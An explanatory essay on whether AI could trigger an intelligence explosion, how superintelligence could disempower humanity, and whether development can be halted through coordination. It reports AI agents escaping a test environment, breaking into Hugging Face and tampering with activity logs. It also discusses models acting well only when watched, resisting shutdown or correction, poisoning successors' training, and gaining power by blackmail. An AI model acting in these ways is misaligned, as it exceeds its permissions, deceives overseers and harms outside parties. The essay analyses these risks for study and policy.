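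Ramez Naam doesn't expect an intelligence explosion soon. His analysis of OpenAI's data found that AI reliably completes only short research tasks, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, because each unit of progress has cost more than the last even as progress has sped up. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He points out that AI went from unreliable arithmetic to advanced mathematical research within a few years, and he thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same to happen there. However, checking a proof is quick, while testing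 an AI method can take weeks and many chips.

### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, proposes a way to measure how close the loop of AI improving AI is to sustaining itself without more people or chips.

The test follows an improvement around the loop. Suppose a new model scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index. Using it increases the company's research effort by some percentage. The extra effort leads to more efficient algorithms, which raise the score of the next model. If one extra point leads to more than one further point, the gains grow each time around. If it leads to less than one, they shrink. The condition is

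a × b × c > 1

where *a* is r, the returns to research effort, *b* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and *c* is the number of index points gained from a given proportional increase in efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues set *a* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set *c* at 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and index scores. The condition then requires *b* to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each new point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

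To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had no effect on research productivity at the start of that period and had quadrupled it by the end, productivity rose by an average of about 9 percent per point, and the product of the three factors is about 0.56.

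Feedback of this strength can add a lot to progress without sustaining itself. One extra point leads to another 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, then 0.18 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI would eventually more than double the effect of each improvement that came from adding people or chips, but progress would not keep accelerating without those additions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, which it calls a reproduction number, after the epidemiological term for the number of people each patient infects. In its model, AI could cross the threshold before anyone saw an acceleration, and rapid progress can also happen below it.

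The estimate of 9 percent is probably too high. It uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. It also treats a gain in researchers' productivity as if it applied to computing power for experiments as well. The table shows the results of other assumptions about how much AI has increased research effort over the same 16 points.

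| Assumed increase in research effort | Rise per index point | Further points from one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, as Anthropic's staff estimated for their own output | 9% | 0.56 |
| 2 times, the top of METR's survey | 4% | 0.28 |
| 1.6 times, if labour quadruples but is only a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| 1.4 times, the bottom of METR's survey | 2% | 0.14 |

In the last two rows, the loop would have to be about five and seven times as strong to sustain itself. Both figures are within the range of five to ten that Naam found using his own model.

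The 9 percent probably understates the effect of the latest improvements, because it is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Suppose research effort rose fourfold in total, but the first eight points raised it by only 20 percent. Each of the next eight points would then have raised it by about 15 percent, which is right at the threshold. If the total increase were twofold, each of the later points would have raised it by only about 6 percent.

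The threshold also depends on how quickly algorithms have improved. Estimates in the paper range from 1.5-fold a year, for the early phase of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for all methods combined. If research effort tripled each year, the tenfold figure would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the paper's own estimate of 9 percent would exceed it. The 1.5-fold figure would raise the threshold to about 42 percent. If companies have recently increased research effort by more than threefold a year, the threshold is also higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share is.

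Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. Their evidence includes OpenAI's increased use of coding models and the improvement on Anthropic's test of research decisions. They also argue that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. This is good evidence about the direction of change, but it doesn't show how soon the feedback will reach the threshold, or whether a shortage of chips or data will weaken it first. In a note for METR, two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

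The paper also allows for an acceleration limited to the "narrow" abilities that AI research needs, such as making code run faster. This would be similar to Chalmers's example of a single skill that amplifies itself. An index that averages many benchmarks might show such an acceleration only faintly.

Better data would narrow the disagreement. The economists ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how many technical advances come from AI. They also suggest a cheap survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. The answers would indicate how much progress could speed up if researchers worked faster but had no more chips.

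### What AI researchers expect

Before AI agents did much research, evidence about a possible intelligence explosion came mostly from asking people. Two early studies interviewed only eight and five AI researchers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, from interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. METR thinks Anthropic may already have reached the low end of that range.

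In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark forecast a different event, giving a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. A system might be able to do that without tripling the pace of progress.

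The most detailed recent study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

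Most participants expected AI to become very good at programming first and then take over more and more of the research. One researcher at a leading company thought a model that was very good at coding would already be close to doing machine-learning research well. Participants disagreed much more about what would happen after that, with university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers have better evidence because they see unreleased models and internal data, but they also have careers and often money invested in the technology.

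The 20 out of 25 result does not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found many candidates through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. People who find the subject important were therefore more likely to be invited and probably more likely to agree. The interviews also took place before most of the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

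Participants also discussed whether the public would find out that AI was doing advanced AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research models private, and a fifth expected a public release. Many thought companies would want to keep an advantage over competitors, and some argued that scarce chips would be more valuable for research than for serving customers. Others replied that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. If companies did keep these models private, benchmarks of released models could show an acceleration months after it began.

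## How superintelligent machines could kill or permanently disempower humanity

High intelligence makes a machine good at reaching its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are, so a superintelligent machine might work on mathematics and medicine without harming anyone. The argument that superintelligence could lead to catastrophe therefore depends on three further premises: that a very intelligent machine can have goals that conflict with human survival, that many such goals would give it reasons to gain power and resist correction, and that people will find it hard to give machines the goals they intend.

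### Why intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nobody should rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine realising that killing people is wrong. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could use that skill to cure cancer or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

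The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths. Even if anyone who fully understood those truths would act on them, a machine could be superb at planning without having that understanding. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) mentions a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to discover that it ought to win.

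Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build. It removes one reason to expect superintelligence to be safe, but isn't by itself a reason to expect it to be dangerous. Carlsmith credits Chalmers with the point that intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. Language models give some reason for hope because they learn a great deal about what people value from human writing, but a system could understand those values without sharing them, as a confidence trickster does with his victims.

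### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. Without them, it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues in a single step that a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while it is off.

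Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue them. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence". Examples include continued existence, money and computing power. An agent also has a reason to keep its present goals, because it will stop working towards them if someone changes them. This matters most for safety, because a machine given the wrong goal has a reason to stop its developers from correcting it, or to hide the mistake.

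A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another copy with the same goals keeps running. Bostrom therefore thinks that preserving its goals may matter more to such a program than preserving itself. He also describes cases where an agent would choose to change its own goals, for instance to make a promise that others could trust.

A machine's reasons to seek power are often too weak to determine what it does. A robot whose only goal is to win today's game has little use for a data centre, and one that expects its owners to catch it has good reason to behave. The argument that machines will seek power is strongest for those that plan well, have long-term goals and stand a real chance of getting away with it. This makes it hard to test machines before trusting them, because a weak machine with bad goals may do best by cooperating until it is stronger.

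The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the worry confuses intelligence with the urge to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that evolution gave people the instincts to survive and dominate, and that machines, which did not evolve, will lack them unless someone builds them in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in a public exchange that year that a robot told to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to see that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Bostrom makes a similar point about people, who have no "drive" to file tax returns but file them to stay out of trouble.

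LeCun is right that nothing compels a machine to want power for its own sake. He also argued that engineers could give machines objectives, such as obeying an order to shut down, that override dangerous ones. That would answer Omohundro's argument if the engineers could do it reliably.

### Why goals are hard to specify and instil

Developers can reward the wrong thing, or reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned to pursue something else. Training adjusts a model until it behaves well by some measure, but Carlsmith points out that developers who work this way don't directly control or understand the model's objectives. A model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is a high score may behave identically in every test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one precondition for danger that some AI systems will be able to tell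 whether they are in training or in use. That would let a system behave well only when it expected to be checked.

Russell's best-known example of rewarding the wrong thing, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is a recommender system that maximises clicks. Its designers expect it to learn what users like, but it can also get more clicks by changing users so that their choices are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system would learn to make people more extreme. It would need no information about politics, only data on which sequences of posts lead to more clicks.

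Whether a recommender system learns to change its users depends on how engineers train it. Suppose a user will always click on cookery videos 10 percent of the time. They would click on a first conspiracy video only 8 percent of the time, but after seeing one they would click on further ones 15 percent of the time. A system that maximises the chance of the next click always recommends cookery and can expect one click from ten recommendations. A system that maximises total clicks over those ten recommends conspiracy videos and can expect about 1.4. Large recommenders like those Meta built mostly learn to predict the next action from recorded behaviour, so this part of their training doesn't reward them for changing users. Reinforcement learning aimed at long-term engagement could reward them for it. In simulations published in 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found that some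 training methods, but not others, led systems to influence the data they would see later.

A study of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues supports part of Russell's story. It compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users against the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed users more angry and hostile political posts, and they did not prefer the political posts it selected. Maximising engagement therefore seems to give users something other than what they want.

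There is much less evidence that recommenders make people more extreme. During the 2020 election in the United States, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. The experiment could have missed an effect that takes years, or one that appears only when everyone's feed changes at once. Still, Russell's example is better for illustrating how an objective can go wrong than for describing what recommenders have done.

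A company that dislikes what its recommendation algorithm does can change it or turn it off. The argument for existential risk is about systems that could prevent their operators from doing either.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, a large group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information without authorisation. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents tests of their computer security skills, which they were supposed to complete in isolation from each other. Instead, the agents communicated and got out of their test environment. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

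METR, which investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to work out how the tests were scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

The incident is good evidence that agents working on an ordinary assignment can go far beyond it, cooperate with each other and tamper with evidence. It also fits Bostrom's account of instrumental reasons. The agents sought access to off-limits systems because information about the scoring was useful for the task, and they didn't need to be given ambition or hostility to do so. The developer's monitoring was too weak to stop them before they harmed another company.

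But the incident is not evidence that the agents wanted to survive, hurt people or control anything in the long run. They were already taking a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was closer to their assignment than it would have been for agents asked to write a report. People also discovered what had happened and moved to contain the agents. An extinction scenario would require far more capable systems and the failure of every later attempt to stop them.

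### From disobedience to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hating people, but that extinction needs a separate explanation. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster could leave many survivors. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people couldn't intervene in time and why no group of survivors could adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki treat an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that also need their own explanations.

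Carlsmith describes how a machine could gain power. It could pay, persuade, or blackmail people. Copies of it might coordinate much better than human groups, and it could develop new technology, including weapons. Much of this could be peaceful. A machine that supplied valuable goods and services might gain control of important systems because people chose to rely on it. It could then attack humanity or disregard the conditions people need to live, such as clean water and a habitable climate. It would have a reason to do so if people threatened its plans or competed with it for resources.

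Such a machine would also face obstacles. Carlsmith notes that new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, all of which take time, and that the world's infrastructure is built for humans. Until robots could run power stations and make chips, a machine that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. It would therefore have a reason to keep many people alive at first, even if it didn't care about them. Disempowerment is easier to explain than extinction because a machine could achieve it by controlling the most important decisions, without reaching every person on Earth.

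Carlsmith also thinks people may correct the problem before it gets this far. Governments might respond to a frightening accident with recalls, regulations or an international ban. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. But corrections take time, and cautious developers may fall behind rivals who skip expensive safety measures.

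### What an intelligence explosion adds

Rapid progress would make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose developers need six months to find and fix a dangerous flaw. If progress becomes ten times as fast as it is today, AI will advance in those six months as much as it now would in five years, and the fix may be useless for the systems that then exist.

Some defences could speed up too. Chan and colleagues think attackers and defenders in computer security might both act at the speed of AI. Biology is less favourable to defenders, because a virus spreads unaided, while people have to distribute a vaccine.

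An intelligence explosion could also weaken human oversight. As AI takes over research, people lose opportunities to notice problems, and eventually the expertise to understand them. They could use AI systems to check others, but Chan and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem and report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A system with bad goals might "poison" the training of its successor so that it shares those goals.

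Small errors could accumulate even without sabotage. If each generation of AI had a 98 percent chance of preserving the intended goals and nobody corrected the failures, the chance that the goals survived 20 generations would be about two thirds. People would have 40 years to notice a failure if a new generation appeared every two years, but less than two years if one appeared every month. However, an AI with bad goals would have the same difficulty passing them on, so, like Good's selfish machine, it might be reluctant to build a successor.

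The third danger comes partly from people. Governments, companies and courts can restrain each other as long as none can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. Power could also become more concentrated within a country. A ruler who wants to ignore an election normally needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some may refuse. If obedient machines did those jobs, the ruler would no longer face that check. A permanent dictatorship of this kind could be an existential catastrophe even if every machine did exactly what it was told.

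None of these effects is certain. Chan and colleagues note that AI might surpass people in narrow fields long before it does so generally, that it could also speed up safety research, and that rivals might get the same technology soon enough to preserve a balance of power.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that the intelligence explosion has no empirical support. He argues that sixty years after Good's paper, no system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that human researchers had devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, but over much of that period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He concludes that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms,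 such as surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

El Louadi's claim about self-improvement was reasonable in November 2025, and there is still no AI system that builds its successors by itself. But his data are weak evidence that one never will. MMLU has a maximum score of 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. He also cites a smooth curve of falling prediction error as evidence that nothing had accelerated, but he calculated that curve from the growth of training compute and a known scaling law, so it would have been just as smooth if AI had begun to discover better algorithms. The sixty years without an explosion are also weak evidence of what happens once machines can do research, because for nearly all of that time they couldn't. METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is more relevant, though it falls well short of an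 explosion.

El Louadi's concern about concentrated power is compatible with the concern about extinction. A government that could inspect the largest data centres would be better able to deal with both.

### How people could lose control gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how an existential catastrophe could happen without an intelligence explosion or a coordinated attempt by machines to take over. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do nearly everything better and more cheaply, institutions would lose this reason to keep people satisfied.

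Most people can influence what companies produce because they earn money and choose how to spend it. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Suppose the workers' share fell from 60 to 6 percent while the economy grew tenfold. Workers would have the same total income as before, but only a tenth of their relative influence. Companies would have much more to gain from serving the machines' owners or the machines themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and economic statistics might look excellent while it happened.

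Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet their basic needs. If AI companies could use land and energy more profitably than people could, they would outbid people for them. A family whose income stayed the same could then lose its home or go hungry, even if the economy had grown tenfold. In the extreme case, people could die out even if no machine tried to kill them.

This outcome could come about without anyone choosing it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide immediately. Young people may stop training for professions that they expect AI to take over, which would give employers another reason to use AI. Voters could try to stop the process, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A government that got most of its revenue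 from taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Making each AI system do what its user wants would not be enough to prevent this, because each company might want its AI to help it compete.

Oil wealth provides a partial comparison. Several governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens have never allowed free elections, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. AI would be a harder test because it could also replace the soldiers, civil servants and journalists those institutions depend on.

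People could also keep some influence by owning shares in AI companies or through payments from the state. The most uncertain part of the argument is whether that influence would last. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to machines doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they can still replace the machines and revise the arrangement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. A gradual process leaves more time to interrupt it than an explosion does, but it may never produce a crisis obvious enough to make people act.

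### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI will transform society as electricity did, over decades, because businesses need time to develop useful products and reorganise their work around them. They expect hospitals, banks and other organisations where mistakes can do serious harm to be especially slow. In their view, people will remain in control, and more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

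They also distinguish capability from power. An intelligent system can do only what people permit, so they recommend limiting its access, monitoring it and adding fail-safes that work even if its goals are wrong. They find it implausible that a company would put an AI that interpreted instructions in absurd ways in charge of something important, since the AI would already have failed at smaller tasks. Engineers have used similar methods to make aviation and nuclear power much safer.

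This is a serious alternative to the view that only perfect goals can keep people safe. But AI companies adopt their own products much faster than hospitals adopt them, and they could have superhuman research systems long before most businesses reorganise around older ones. The Hugging Face incident took place inside a leading AI company, during tests meant to keep the agents contained. Success at smaller tasks is also weak evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere if it can detect tests.

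Kulveit's argument poses a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because it applies even if AI spreads slowly. Keeping people in charge has disadvantages, and those who do it may lose out to competitors who don't. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that regulators already make airlines pay for safety, and that all airlines can afford it when the same rules apply to everyone. That reply is convincing within one country but less so between rival states.

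### How likely is catastrophe?

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability that each would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. His estimates concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The final column gives the probability that the premise and all earlier ones are true.

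| Premise | Probability | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
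| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith called the figures unstable and subjective. Using low or high estimates for the premises gave him results from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Adding just ten percentage points to the probability of each of the four middle premises would produce a revision of that size, raising the result from 5.1 to 10.4 percent.

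Splitting an argument into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can make its conclusion look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to say that anything is 98 percent likely, so every extra premise tends to lower the final number. They may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating the later ones. Suppose two safeguards each have a 70 percent chance of failing in a careless world and a 10 percent chance in a careful one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each safeguard then has a 40 percent chance of failing overall. Multiplying 40 percent by 40 percent gives 16 percent, but the chance that both fail is 25 percent, because the failure of the first is evidence that the world is careless.

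Carlsmith anticipated these problems. He made a version with only three premises, which also came to about 5 percent, though he acknowledged that he was used to his original numbers by then. He also noted that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so the product is a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI. It excludes other dangers, including human misuse of AI. In a related criticism, Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?" argues that asking which steps lead to disaster makes safety seem like the normal outcome. One could also ask which steps lead to a world where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety also needed six things to go right, multiplying their probabilities could make it look improbable.

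Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think extinction is by far the most likely result. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. They expect its goals to be only loosely related to what its developers rewarded, because developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. They also think humanity will get only one attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

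Carlsmith's view differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's partly because they answer different questions. Carlsmith includes the possibility that nobody builds dangerous systems by 2070, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask what happens if someone does build superintelligence. If Carlsmith's first two premises are treated as certain, his probabilities for the other four give about 10 percent. Someone who was 95 percent confident in each of those four would get 81 percent. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people would correct their mistakes in time.

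The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can produce unintended goals, but it doesn't show that this is nearly certain. AI developers can, to some extent, inspect a model, test it in artificial situations and stop training when something looks wrong, and evolution involved nothing similar. The claim that there will be only one attempt depends on how quickly AI becomes powerful enough to prevent correction. If its abilities grow gradually, developers can learn from failures in weaker systems, as they did after the Hugging Face incident. A stronger system may still fail in ways that weaker ones never did.

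## Whether the development of superintelligence can be stopped

The returns to research and the supply of chips affect what will happen if AI research continues. Whether it continues depends on what companies and governments do. Those who claim that people will build superintelligence because nobody will or can stop the research usually argue that competition makes restraint impossible, or that people eventually develop every useful technology.

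### Vinge's and Bostrom's claims

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress towards superintelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought each advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also expected safety rules to fail under competition, because any rules strict enough to control a superintelligent machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, and people would prefer the unrestricted machine despite the danger.

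This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but it works less well against a ban that all the leading countries want, because a government gains nothing by being the first to build something that kills everyone. Vinge could reply that the danger builds gradually. Each advance may be profitable and nearly harmless, like routine improvements to search engines, and nobody knows in advance which one will make the technology too dangerous, so even a government that is terrified of superintelligence may still want a slightly better system for designing aircraft.

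In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a broader idea, the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He argues that neglecting a technology only delays it, because better instruments and knowledge from other fields gradually make it easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

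The conjecture applies only if scientific and technological development in general continues, and Bostrom notes that someone could accept it and still expect that development to cease. If governments stopped AI research but let research on chips, brains and mathematics continue, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture would imply that someone will eventually build superintelligence, if it is possible.

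Bostrom also explains how the conjecture could be false. A capability might be possible but too difficult to reach, no matter how long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could, even as other research continued. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming the conclusion. The conjecture has no time limit, so it is compatible with a delay of 500 years.

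### A race between two developers

Whether competing developers will hold back depends on what each stands to gain and lose. Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the other developer does. If the rival pauses, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the situation Vinge describes.

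Now suppose that if one or both developers race, there is also a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that reduces each developer's payoff by 10. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so each payoff falls by 2 unless both pause.

| Outcome | Payoffs without the shared risk | Payoffs with the shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
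| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

A developer does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and by racing if it expects its rival to race (0 rather than −1). Mutual pause and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and two developers who would both rather pause may race because they don't trust each other. If *q* is the probability that the rival pauses, the average payoff is 3*q* − (1 − *q*) for pausing and 2*q* for racing, so pausing is better when *q* is above one half.

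A greater danger reduces the trust required. If *d* is the expected loss from racing, pausing is the better choice when

q × d > 1

If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, *d* is 4, and pausing is the better choice when confidence that the rival will pause exceeds 25 percent. If the chance is 10 percent or less, pausing isn't the better choice even with complete confidence in the rival. These percentages depend on the arbitrary figure of 10 for the loss. If the loss were 100, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would have the same effect as a 10 percent chance does here.

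In practice, whether developers race depends on how large each believes the risk to be. If one of two developers believes it is 5 percent and the other 20 percent, the first will race. If the second knows this, it will race too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible idea.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same whether one developer races or both do. If each project has its own independent 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the risk with two racers is 36 percent. Racing when the other developer races then has a payoff of 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, which is worse than the −1 from pausing, so pausing is always the better choice. Alternatively, a developer without competition might take more care. If that lowered the risk from a single racer to 5 percent, racing alone would have a payoff of 3.5, and each developer would want to be the only one racing. People who think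 their own company or country should build superintelligence first, because it is more responsible than the others, seem to assume something like this.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, analyses similar games and concludes that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a rival with slightly worse judgment is racing without doing any safety work. The developer's best choice in this model is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because the rival gets half the benefit of that work. Losing to a rival who is halfway to full safety is better than an even chance of winning a race in which neither side does safety work. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and this result depends on the rival using the safety research.

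### Technologies that people have held back

Grace thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of food. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn his discovery into a drug until 1939.

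In 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, fearing that they might create new diseases. Other researchers complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to replace most of the pause with safety rules that depended on the risk of each experiment. The pause shows that scientists in a competitive field can stop for a while. But few laboratories could do the experiments then, and the scientists stopped to find a safe way to continue, so Asilomar is not a precedent for giving up a technology.

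Restraint over human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, although researchers in China have cloned monkeys. Many countries forbid human cloning, and Grace points out that they mostly came to do so without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became babies. However, few people want to clone themselves, and a country that cloned its best engineers would wait more than twenty years for the clones to start work.

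Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in a treaty that banned such weapons but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president didn't admit the truth until 1992. The United States suspected a violation for years but didn't restart its offensive programme, probably because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. In terms of the game, one side raced alone for about two decades and gained very little.

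AI will be harder to restrict than human cloning or biological weapons, because a company or country that raced ahead in it could gain far more. Cloning people never promised much profit, whereas the largest technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on computers for AI. AI also has more military value than a disease, which can infect the army that releases it. Software that finds weaknesses in enemy networks or plans supply routes doesn't carry that risk.

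AI development may be easier to detect than biological weapons development. A laboratory that grows anthrax can fit into an ordinary building and look like one that makes vaccines. Training a leading AI model requires an enormous data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is visible from space. However, an outside observer can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

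### Chips, costs and open models

A restriction is easier to enforce when few developers have to comply. If each has an independent 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 77 percent with five developers and 8 percent with 50.

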